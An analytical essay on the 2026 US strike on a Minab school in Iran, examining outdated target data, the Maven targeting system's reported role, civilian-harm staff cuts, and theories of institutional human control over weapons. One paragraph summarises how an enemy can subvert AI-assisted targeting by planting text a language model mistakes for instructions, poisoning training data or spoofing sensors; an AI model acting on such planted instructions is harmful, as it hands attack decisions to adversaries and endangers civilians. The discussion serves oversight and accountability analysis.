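On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Nobody who approved the strike appears to have known that the building was a school. In Gaza, by the officers' account, commanders had decided in advance how many civilians an attack could kill, so Minab is a more direct test of whether a targeting process catches errors. Most of the failures investigators have described happened before the final approval, some of them years before. Yet the school was easy to recognise from above, and one person with a few minutes to study a recent picture would probably have noticed it.

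### An old label on a new school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school shared a block with naval buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reports that the school building once belonged to the naval base and that between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. A Reuters investigation, carried by the Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, shows that anyone could also have found the school online.

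American records still described the school building as part of the base. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the military's authoritative target database, which dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entries. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. Congress's auditors reported long-standing deficiencies in the database in 2020, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

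The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a commercial satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The imagery behind the strike may therefore have shown a school too, in which case its age mattered less than whether anyone looked at it closely.

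A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, created the coordinates for the strike from the DIA's outdated data, according to a New York Times report quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *We Own the Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security adds that the officers reportedly did not check the data against current imagery.

The database may have been wrong about the neighbouring naval buildings as well as the school. Minab's mayor has said that the military closed the whole compound about 15 years ago, according to doc.surf, a copy of Wikipedia. Just Security, however, treats the naval buildings as a lawful target.

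### The attack and the death toll

Saturday is a working day in Iran, and the children were in class. American officials said the air campaign began at 9.45 a.m. local time, according to Amnesty International (2026), and the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. The weapons were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that the US Navy fires from ships, so there was no pilot who might have seen the playground on approach.

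The most detailed reconstruction comes from a fact-finding mission of the UN Human Rights Council, which reported in September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), the mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, and found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart. After the first hit the lower floor, children went upstairs, where the second missile killed many of them. Just Security's earlier account describes three missiles, the second of which hit a prayer room where the principal had moved the pupils while calling their parents to collect them.

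The mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact". The missiles therefore hit the building the Americans had aimed at, but this finding does not establish whether the Americans knew it was a school. Human Rights Watch (2026) also found that accurate guided munitions had hit the site. The missiles worked as intended, so a supervisor watching for malfunctions would have seen nothing wrong.

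Nobody has published a final count of the dead. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) reported in March that the agency could not reach the site to check. The published figures are:

- **Iranian state media:** 168, as reported in Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.
- **Legal analysts in March:** at least 165 in Just Security, and at least 175 in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026).
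- **Amnesty in June:** more than 150, including 120 children, in Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026).
- **Bloomberg in September:** more than 150, including at least 123 children, in Erfan's summary.
- **The UN mission in September:** at least 156 according to YAC News, but 157 according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).
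- **Airwars in October:** at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded at the school and a pharmacy beside it, according to Airwars (2026).

### What Maven contributed

Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the campaign. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target and proposed how to attack it. A building could remain a target through all of these steps because someone had listed it as military years earlier.

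Accounts differ on whether the software did anything more to cause the strike. AI Productivity's *Pentagon Investigates Whether AI Targeting Error Led to Iran School Bombing* relays the earliest account, which comes from This Week in Worcester, a local news site. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, quotes the preliminary inquiry as the New York Times reported it. Bloomberg's account relies on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review.

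| Date in 2026 | Account | Role of the software | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | This Week in Worcester | An AI program flagged the school's position from archived intelligence | Unspecified findings, with few details |
| March | New York Times | None; a "human error" with outdated data | People familiar with the preliminary inquiry |
| Late March | Just Security | It may have passed on the old label or failed to question it, though officials thought an AI error unlikely | Press reports and legal analysis |
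| September | Bloomberg, in Erfan's summary | It cut hours of work on target lists to minutes, and did not flag the stale file as some staff had expected | Officials involved in the unpublished review |
| September | Palantir, Maven's supplier | No evidence of fault; the company is not responsible for the data or for finding gaps in them | Company statement to Bloomberg |
| October | Bloomberg, as cited by EconoTimes | It recommended the site as a target | Second-hand report |

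The New York Times and Bloomberg accounts can be reconciled because one explains where the false information came from and the other explains why nobody noticed it. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon blamed AI, but the findings in the article list outdated intelligence and staffing cuts alongside overreliance on AI. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence but amplifies existing failures.

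The harder conflict is over whether Maven recommended the school. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select or remove targets. If Maven ranks sites that the database already lists as military, it could still have recommended a school that people misclassified long ago. Nobody has published the records that would settle this, and the witnesses include staff with a reason to blame the software they relied on and Palantir, which has a reason to blame the data.

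The role of Claude, the language model in Maven, is even less clear. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while the reports that NOTUS cited said it helped organise that many attacks. These are different tasks, and neither account links Claude specifically to the school.

There is good evidence that American missiles hit the building Central Command had targeted, that the DIA's entry wrongly described it as military, and that AI helped staff prepare targets much faster than before. The evidence does not establish that AI chose the school. It is also unclear whether Maven had any function at the time that should have caught the error. Bloomberg reports that Palantir added one afterwards, which suggests that Maven had lacked it.

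### Where each failure lay

Just Security divides American targeting into six phases and places the probable failure in the second, target development, when staff must confirm that an object is a lawful target and that the information about it is current. The commander's decision comes two phases later. The DIA's old entry and the analyst's lost note date from years before anyone planned this campaign.

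The military had a procedure for catching such errors, called *target vetting*, which checks the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target but is optional under American doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether the review included vetting. Either the vetting missed the school's playground, or someone with authority left out the check most likely to find it.

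Military lawyers were another possible safeguard, because American doctrine places one at each level of command to confirm that targets are lawful. Just Security argues that a legal review based on the DIA's classification would not have exposed the mistake. The lawyer would have been like a reviewer who relies on the same data as the machine, except that here the shared error came from a database that people maintained by hand.

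The civilian-harm staff were probably the people best placed to question the file, but most of them had gone. Hvylya, reporting an investigation by The Economist, says the heaviest losses at Central Command were among planners and people in strike cells, whose job was to flag when changed conditions had made a target dangerous. The Economist found Central Command's civilian-harm team at a third of its former strength, while Bloomberg reported a fall from ten people to one. Bloomberg also reported that no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

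These cuts were part of a wider policy. ProPublica describes how the Pentagon dissolved its civilian-protection mission as Hegseth made "lethality" a priority. The department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept (2026), and the Pentagon also scrapped a database of civilian-harm records. The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reported that the department's own watchdog found the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the civilian-harm measures it was required to adopt.

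Current and former civilian-harm staff told ProPublica that it is impossible to know whether a full team would have saved the school. Ten people could not have studied 1,000 targets in a day, and they might have spent their time on sites in crowded cities. But they could have checked fixed targets in the weeks and months before the war, and one person was far less likely to check this school.

Haste affected both preparation and approval. According to Bloomberg, the first day's strikes followed an order in late February for an extensive assault, and staff had much less time to finalise targets than in past conflicts. Whoever ordered that pace had limited each reviewer's time before any of them opened the file on Minab.

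The reliance on Maven is the failure closest to automation bias, but in the experiments people accepted a wrong answer from the machine, while at Central Command some staff reportedly took the absence of a warning as reassurance. Palantir says that finding faulty intelligence was not its responsibility. If both accounts are right, the staff were counting on a check that nobody was performing. A commander could have prevented this by writing down which person or system had to confirm that each entry was current.

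The final approval seems to have followed the rules. Admiral Cooper insisted that humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, and the retired general David Petraeus told a conference in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That person would have seen a file that described a naval building. Requiring human approval therefore did not protect the school, because the approver had no reason to refuse.

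The missiles hit the school at an interval. Just Security asks whether anyone reassessed the target between them, which is still unclear. If officers had programmed all the strikes in advance, new information could not have stopped the second one. If someone saw the result of the first strike and continued, the failure was at the point of attack after all.

### The case for a better reviewer

Someone who thinks human control depends on the operator's decision can read the same facts differently. The building was fixed, no enemy was hiding it, and its markings were visible in pictures that anyone could buy. An analyst who looked at the site in 2019 noticed the changes. On this view, human judgement worked the one time a person is known to have looked carefully, and the failure was in the database that should have passed on the analyst's finding.

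Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven, takes a similar view. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. On this view, the officers who built and approved the target had a duty to check it, whatever the state of the database, and blaming systemic failure understates their responsibility.

Time was short, but there may still have been enough to compare each target's file with a recent picture. At an assumed 15 minutes per comparison, a thousand targets would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. Even if each comparison took four times as long, the American military could have managed it, especially as staff could have done much of the work before the war. Even at the 72 seconds per decision implied by the Army's goal for Maven, a reviewer with the right picture on the screen might have recognised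 a playground.

This argument is convincing about what would have saved the school, but it gives weaker support to a rule about final approval, because the reviewer it describes works earlier, during target development, when analysts can still go back and check a doubt. That reviewer also has current imagery, time and the authority to remove a target. Shanahan's own account also points to institutional causes. He described targeting as a moribund career that withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs.

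The 1999 US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly caused by reliance on an outdated map, supports both readings. Just Security cites it to show that stale target data were a known risk long before machine learning. Because people made this mistake without AI, removing Maven would not remove the risk. Commanders had also known of the risk for 27 years, so they had good reason to require someone to look at each site again.

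### What Central Command changed

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a summary in The Yeshiva World. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has also added more open-source intelligence and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

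The open-source material is the most promising change because it gives reviewers evidence from outside the DIA's database. A simple comparison with public maps might have flagged the Minab school, and software can run that comparison on thousands of sites. But some staff had already relied on Maven for a check that it did not perform. Now that it does perform one, they have more reason to skip their own checks, and nobody has published a test of how many outdated entries the new version misses.

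Maven also cannot correct the authoritative database. If it flags a school and an analyst removes that target from one plan, the false entry could reappear in the next plan unless someone corrects the record. The lost note of 2019 was this kind of failure. The Intercept reported in July that the Pentagon had been developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments of civilian harm. The Civilian Protection Center still had nine staff at the time.

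### Accountability so far

The government has neither directly accepted blame nor released its findings. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a US official told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. Defense One (2026) reported that Hegseth told Congress the United States does not target civilians and would investigate. In April, 11 senators wrote to him that the strike reflected a broader disregard for civilian harm.

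The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) reported in June that the investigation was in its final stages. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for months.

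The military also delayed its standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that staff finished the first two stages of the damage assessment within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible. Leaders then held off for months on ordering the third stage, the intelligence review. It would have helped establish how a school stayed on the target list. Other entries in the same database could have had the same fault while the war continued.

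Lawyers disagree about whether the strike was a crime. Just Security argued in March that the failure to verify the target broke the law on precautions, but that a war-crimes prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, was unlikely to succeed without proof of intent. It thought a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law was more realistic, if investigators can tie the failure to a particular person. The UN mission went further in September, finding "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission believed American forces had acted recklessly before the strike.

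The two conclusions are closer than they seem, because they concern different offences. Just Security mainly assessed the crime of *intentionally* attacking a civilian object, while the mission's finding concerns an attack launched without proper care about what it would hit. The mission also applied a lower standard of proof than a criminal court does, and its report is not legally binding. *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) returned to the legality of the strike in November.

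A White House spokesperson responded to the report by accusing the Human Rights Council of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In late October, eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

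## In what sense can an institution control a weapon?

Whoever approved the Minab strike apparently had no reason to refuse it, so if the Americans lacked control, the fault was probably not in that decision. Critics of the operator's role would say that the institution lacked control, but it is not obvious what this means. A driver controls a car by watching the road and turning the wheel, but an armed force has no single place from which it watches and steers, and its knowledge is divided among people who may never meet. Several theories try to explain how such an organisation can still control a weapon, but a theory is useful as a standard only if an armed force could fail to meet it.

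### Control spread over the targeting process

The simplest theory describes what armed forces already do. According to the ICRC post, Ekelhof's F-16 example came from research that included interviews and conversations with more than 50 practitioners and observation of military exercises. Ekelhof (2019) concluded in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

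The targeting practice Ekelhof studied does not fit the usual assumptions in debates about human control that there is one ultimate decision, such as pulling a trigger, and that in ordinary war a person controls the weapon at that moment. Staff often approve a compound as a target before considering which weapon to use against it. Their decision does more than the pilot's to determine whether the strike is lawful, although it does not directly cause a bomb to fall.

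Ekelhof's account is hard to dispute as a description of where people make decisions, but it does not show that those decisions amount to control. The decisions behind the Minab strike were also spread among many people, including the analysts who kept the database, the officers who built the target list, the lawyers and the commanders. Each of them could assume that somebody else had checked the building. The account needs a standard for distinguishing a process like this from one that provides control.

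### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed such a standard in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They took two conditions from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility and adapted them to systems that combine people and machines.

The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. As *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains, this depends on whether the system's behaviour changes when those reasons change. Engineers usually think of control differently, as a causal link like the one between a steering wheel and the wheels of a car.

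The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand it well enough to be morally responsible for what it does. This person does not have to be present at the attack. Philosophers use tracing for cases such as drunk driving, where the driver cannot steer properly when the crash happens but is responsible because they chose earlier to drink and drive.

Suppose that six hours before the F-16 strike, families fleeing the fighting move into the compound. Their arrival is a strong moral reason to call off the attack. The process meets the tracking condition if their arrival would stop the attack. For that to happen, a drone must film the families, an analyst must recognise them as civilians, the report must reach an officer who can withdraw the target, and the order must reach the pilot, who does not need to know why. If any of these steps fails, the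 strike goes ahead despite the families' presence.

A JDAM steers itself to fixed coordinates, so if the families arrive just after the bombs have left the aircraft, nobody can respond. The choice of weapon therefore helps determine how late the system can still track such a change. The NATO pilot who steered a weapon away from a church in 1999 could react later than the F-16 pilot because he could still guide his weapon.

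Whether a strike meets the tracing condition depends on who understood enough. The intelligence officer knows the compound but may not know how far the bomb might stray. The weapons specialist can judge that but doesn't know the compound. The commander who approves the strike receives a summary from each and knows that whoever approves it is responsible for the deaths. If the summaries are honest and the commander understands them, the strike probably meets the condition, even if the commander is asleep when the bombs fall.

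An attack can meet only one of the two conditions, tracking and tracing. At Minab, tracking failed because the building had been a school for about ten years and this did not change the attack. Tracing may still have held, because senior officers could understand what a Tomahawk does and what might happen if nobody checked the targets. Conversely, tracing would fail if software responded correctly to every relevant fact but no one involved understood how.

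Tracking also leaves open whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that the condition is not morally neutral, so two people can agree on it and still disagree about whether a particular attack meets it. If the Israeli officers' account is right, strikes in Gaza responded closely to their commanders' reasons, including the limits on civilian deaths. Someone who considers those limits unlawful will say that the system tracked the wrong reasons. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* addresses a further problem, that the relevant reasons may permit more than one action. Two conscientious commanders can weigh the same expected harm against the same military advantage and decide differently, so tracking would rule out some attacks without settling every case.

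An enemy can also defeat both conditions while an analyst approves every target. Küsters and Conradie describe three ways to do this: planting text that a language model mistakes for an instruction, corrupting a model's training data, and feeding false signals to sensors. The analyst then approves a plausible recommendation that the enemy has in effect written. An armed force that checks its system only in peacetime, when nobody is trying to deceive it, will therefore overestimate how well the system tracks.

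### Working out what a prediction means

A system can respond to a moral reason only if someone or something recognises it. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that AI makes people's part in this work more important. They draw on the economic principle that when a product becomes cheaper, demand rises for whatever people use with it, as cheaper cars raise demand for petrol. Machine learning makes statistical predictions easier to produce, so demand rises for the good data and clear judgement an organisation needs to use them well.

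Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their breakdown of a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. When a drone films a truck, the video is the data. Software might predict a 90% chance that the truck is a missile launcher. Judgement is deciding whether 90% is high enough to fire, and the action is firing or holding fire.

The answer to that question depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, so the software cannot settle it by predicting better. Suppose commanders consider a wrongful attack four times as bad as letting a launcher escape. They break even when a truck is 80% likely to be a launcher, because five such attacks would on average destroy four launchers and hit one innocent truck. If they consider a wrongful attack nineteen times as bad, the break-even point is 95%. Given the same video and a prediction between those two figures, the first group would fire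 and the second would not. The law limits how commanders may weigh these mistakes, but an algorithm cannot work out the right ratio from the video.

An organisation also has to judge whether its data fit the question. According to the officers, the Israeli army checked Lavender's lists only for affiliation with Hamas but then used them to choose whom to attack. At Minab, staff relied on an outdated label. In both cases the organisation lacked *interpretive capacity*, the ability to work out what an output means, how far to trust it and when it does not fit the situation.

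More predictions do not necessarily improve an organisation's performance, according to the paper, as quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security site. Its abstract, reproduced in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), predicts that armed forces will become more complex as they try to supply the missing data and judgement, and that enemies will attack both. An earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), calls human judgement both an organisational strength and a strategic liability.

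The economic argument explains why armed forces need more judgement, but not whether they will provide it. A force that measures success by the number of targets it attacks may see judgement as a delay, and the recent evidence is discouraging. The Pentagon cut most of its civilian-harm staff while Maven was speeding up the preparation of targets, and according to the officers, the Israeli army reduced some reviews to seconds.

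Goldfarb and Lindsay separate prediction from judgement, but Davidovic's work on language-model agents complicates that distinction, because an agent that interprets a commander's request and chooses the evidence does some of both. Later agents may interpret intelligence better than most analysts, and skilled interpretation would then no longer be scarce. Someone with legal authority would still have to decide what the force is trying to achieve and what harm it will accept. An agent could predict the commander's decision, but the prediction would not make that decision lawful or give the commander a reason to stand by it.

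### Feedback and Ashby's law

Judgements made before an attack will sometimes be wrong, so an institution also needs a way to notice and correct its mistakes. Cybernetics, the study of control in machines, animals and organisations, began with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's work on *feedback*. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with the one someone has set and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Küsters and Conradie apply feedback to targeting, where the goal is attacks that comply with humanitarian law and an error is a departure from it. Operators' reviews, error reports, proceedings against those responsible and changes to the system should bring the force back to that goal.

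Küsters and Conradie conclude that the armed forces using AI in Gaza and Iran do not appear to have a working feedback loop, because supervisors have to make decisions at an impossible rate and little happens after mistakes. In April 2026, when they wrote, they thought it increasingly certain that Claude had identified the Minab school as a target. Later reporting has not established this, but their conclusion about the feedback loop does not depend on it.

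*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and divides the control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention. In the Minab case, sensing worked in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached anyone deciding about targets, so nobody intervened.

Feedback can work through a fast loop, which changes an attack before it lands and can save the people at the target, or through a slow loop, in which people learn from an attack afterwards and can save only those at the next target. An armed force could investigate every strike thoroughly, correct its software each month and still bomb a school on the first day of a war. Anyone who claims that adaptive control can replace a person at the moment of attack therefore has to show that the fast loop works too.

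Küsters and Conradie also call the safety limits built into models such as Claude a cybernetic control mechanism, and argue that removing them removes feedback. This is only partly right, because a built-in limit blocks some outputs regardless of what has happened on the battlefield, like a speed limiter in a truck. It becomes part of a feedback loop only if someone learns that the model has refused a request and reconsiders the plan.

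The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby added the *law of requisite variety*, which concerns how much a controller must be able to do. It is often summarised as "only variety can absorb variety". Suppose four things can go wrong with an approved attack: the target has moved, civilians have arrived, cloud hides the site, or the enemy is jamming satellite signals. Each is either true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible situations, which Ashby calls *disturbances*. The operator sees which one has occurred and chooses a response.

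This argument assumes that the same response to different disturbances leads to different outcomes. An operator who can only approve or reject has two responses for 16 disturbances, so at least one response must cover eight or more of them, which leads to at least eight different outcomes. With eight responses, at least one must still cover two or more disturbances, so there are at least two outcomes. In general, the number of outcomes cannot be lower than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, rounded up.

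| Responses | Example | Fewest possible outcomes from 16 disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attack whatever happens | 16 |
| 2 | Approve or reject | 8 |
| 8 | Attack now or later, with either of two weapons, at either of two aim points | 2 |
| 16 | The same choices, with or without sending a drone to look first | 1 |

These are minimums. Eight badly chosen responses could still leave many more than two outcomes.

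The management theorist Stafford Beer, whom Küsters and Conradie cite, applied the idea to companies. An organisation can give its staff more responses, or it can reduce the variety of situations they face. If a commander allows a weapon to be used only on the open sea and in clear weather, perhaps only four of the 16 disturbances can occur. The same operator could then limit the outcomes to two with the same two responses. A lone supervisor can manage a Phalanx, which fires at fast incoming objects around a ship, perhaps partly because someone else has already removed most of the situations the supervisor could not handle.

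The law looks like a proof that an operator with a veto cannot be in control, but its assumptions often fail in targeting:

- **Rejection can give one outcome for many disturbances.** If the operator refuses an attack, the immediate result is the same whether the target has moved or civilians have arrived: nobody fires. An operator who only wants to prevent wrongful strikes can therefore do it with a veto alone. Ashby's minimum applies only if the outcomes also include what the spared target does next, such as sinking a ship.
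- **The controller must know which disturbance has occurred.** The person who approved the Minab strike could have saved the school with a single refusal. That person lacked information, and more responses would not have helped unless one of them was to look again.
- **The law counts outcomes without judging them.** Two remaining outcomes may both be massacres, while eight may all be harmless.
- **The list of disturbances is fixed.** In war the enemy keeps inventing new ones, and nobody can count them in advance.

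Ashby's law is still a useful warning against giving one person two buttons and responsibility for everything that might happen. It cannot be used to measure how much control an armed force has, or to show that a larger institution always has more control. Each added department is another place where a message like the analyst's note can get lost.

### At which stage do people exercise control?

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should abandon the idea of the loop. Like Baum and Laux, DiNapoli says that a person's position relative to the loop depends on which process one considers and does not show how well that person judges. DiNapoli also objects that the idea defines people by their position relative to a machine, when the machine should be subordinate to them.

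The remaining objection is that focusing on the people in the loop overlooks decisions made before anyone uses the system. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. The Navy's investigation blamed the crew, but the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. In the mode they were using, other stations could take over the steering without the helm's agreement. Part of the cause therefore lay with the system's designers, who were not in the loop.

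DiNapoli would replace the loop with a definition under which control is generally meaningful if a human keeps "the ability to understand and shape" a system's outcomes. People can do this as designers and testers, as operators, or as supervisors of the system as a whole. Less involvement in one role requires more in another. DiNapoli compares this to a father who can let his own child walk ahead because he has taught her to stop at the road, but who stays close to a neighbour's child he has not taught.

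The comparison works when the roles guard against the same mistake. If the danger is that a gun will misidentify a bird as a missile, thorough testing can make up for a supervisor's absence. But more thorough testing of the Tomahawk could not have made up for the false entry on the Minab school, because the missile worked. One has to identify which roles could prevent each danger, because the total amount of human involvement does not show this.

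Michael Santoro, a management professor writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, puts most of the control at the design stage. In Santoro's example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see a white van must judge it by cues such as its movements and timing. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, developers can in principle build them into a model. If they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. Santoro concludes that commanders should decide in advance how to balance missed threats against wrongful attacks, rather than leave each operator to do so under fire. Operators would stop second-guessing individual attacks and instead watch for signs that the system as a whole is failing, such as a drift in what it attacks.

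Santoro is persuasive about how to balance errors, which is the same judgement as choosing between 80% and 95%. If each operator chose a different threshold, a civilian's safety would depend on who was on duty. The argument about cues is weaker. Developers can build in only the cues they have thought of, but a soldier may notice ribbons on the van and realise that it belongs to a wedding. Santoro replies that a tired soldier will also misjudge situations that are too new for a model. That is often true, but the soldier can have evidence that the model lacks, and then Santoro's objection to operators who have "no more information than the system itself" would not apply.

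Monitoring for systemic failure also takes time. Suppose a software update raises the rate of wrongful attacks from 2% to 4%. Over 50 attacks, a monitor would expect two mistakes instead of one, which could easily be chance. Over 500 attacks, it would expect 20 instead of 10, which is much clearer, but by then the fault would have caused about ten extra wrongful attacks. The monitor also has to find out which attacks were mistakes, often in places that nobody can visit. This kind of monitoring would have missed Minab, because one false entry among about a thousand targets would not have changed any pattern.

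Design also explains less when the software only advises. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that the challenge with decision-support systems lies less in their design than in how armed forces use them, because their speed and volume put pressure on the rest of the targeting process. The reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence was about how to use the program, which could instead have served as one lead among many.

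Bode and other researchers therefore examine a system over its whole life cycle. In remarks at the UN in June, Bode (2026) defined *human agency* as "the intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes" and stressed that humans and AI systems influence each other. In *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems*, Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues look for threats to this capacity at every stage. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) adds that people keep returning to earlier decisions as new problems appear, so the life cycle is not a series of steps. A map of practices by SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, includes feedback between users and developers as well as intervention by users.

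In another article for the Modern War Institute, Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, gives an example of how the stages interact. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that it will reach a residential area in 15 seconds. It prompts an operator to approve a strike. The operator is still deciding when time runs out. The drone fires, and six civilians die. Trabucco suggests looking beyond the operator to the developers and to the planner who authorised such strikes in remote areas.

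The designers' most important choice in this example is what the drone does if the operator doesn't answer. If it holds fire, the operator is in the loop and the civilians live. If it fires, the operator is only on the loop, with 15 seconds to act. The same operator with the same screen has far less control in the second case, and only someone earlier in the drone's life cycle could have changed that. Trabucco also notes that an operator may react differently when told there is a 95% chance that the target is an enemy than when told there is a 5% chance that it is not, so designers influence the decision even when the operator makes it in time.

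The life-cycle account explains more of the known failures than the design-level argument, because it includes the database, the staff cuts and the orders as well as the software. But it gives less guidance about which of these matters most. Trabucco says that no single stage provides control on its own, and that the stages together do not necessarily provide it either.

### Could an armed force fail the standard?

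If people can exercise control at any stage, an armed force can respond to any bad attack by pointing to a stage at which somebody decided something. Theories of institutional control therefore risk bringing back the empty promises that Article 36 wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude.

DiNapoli's proposal shows the risk most clearly. DiNapoli sees the vagueness of "meaningful human control" as a strength, compares the standard to the "reasonable person" in negligence law, and concludes that the Pentagon already meets it in practice. But courts apply the reasonable-person test to particular cases and regularly find that people have failed it, while no court regularly reviews targeting in this way.

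In DiNapoli's one example of failure, an analyst asks an AI platform for ten priority targets, and the platform's own developers do not understand how it chooses them. The analyst can shape the request but has no meaningful control over the answer. But DiNapoli also accepts that people can come to understand an opaque system by testing it, as Kepler understood how the planets move before Newton explained why. Without a rule about how much testing is enough, an armed force can always claim to have tested enough.

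A standard for human control can also weaken when armed forces exercise less control in practice. Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds that decades of using air-defence systems have shaped what states regard as sufficient human control. An estimated 89 states have these systems, many of which leave the operator with little to do until they must make a decision within seconds. If the standard treats whatever armed forces normally do as appropriate, they cannot collectively fail to meet it.

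An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law treats human control as the structures that people create to manage war, and holds that an autonomous weapon is impermissible if it does not comply with the rules those structures produce. This test is clear, but it is only as strict as the rules, which are often written by the institution using the weapon.

Küsters and Conradie call a system *human beyond the loop* if nobody can reconstruct afterwards how its output led to an attack, and they would ban such systems. An investigator could check whether an armed force meets this standard, and a force could plainly fail it. But a force that met it could still have very little control, because a complete record of a strike does not prevent the strike.

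Minab shows how much the choice of standard matters:

| Standard | What counts as failure | Did the Americans fail at Minab? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | A relevant moral reason would not have changed the attack | Yes; the building's conversion into a school changed nothing |
| Tracing | Nobody understood the system well enough to be responsible for it | Unclear while the Pentagon's inquiry is unpublished |
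| Interpretive capacity | Staff could not tell what an output meant or when it did not fit | Probably; some reportedly expected Maven to flag stale files, which it did not do |
| Adaptive control | A known kind of error happened again | Yes; an outdated map had reportedly led to the bombing of the Chinese embassy in 1999 |
| DiNapoli's definition | No human could understand and shape the outcome | Arguable; people could have removed the target but misunderstood what it was |
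| Reconstruction | Nobody can trace how an output led to the attack | Unclear; investigators have traced the false entry, but not Maven's exact part |

An armed force has to commit to a specific standard before a strike, because if it could choose afterwards, it would choose one it had met. The standard could name a change in the world, who must notice it, who can act on it, by when, and what must then happen to the attack. For example, if a building in the database becomes a school, a named office must correct the entry within 90 days, and no later target list may include the building. The Americans would have failed this rule years before the war, and an auditor could have discovered the failure before anyone died.

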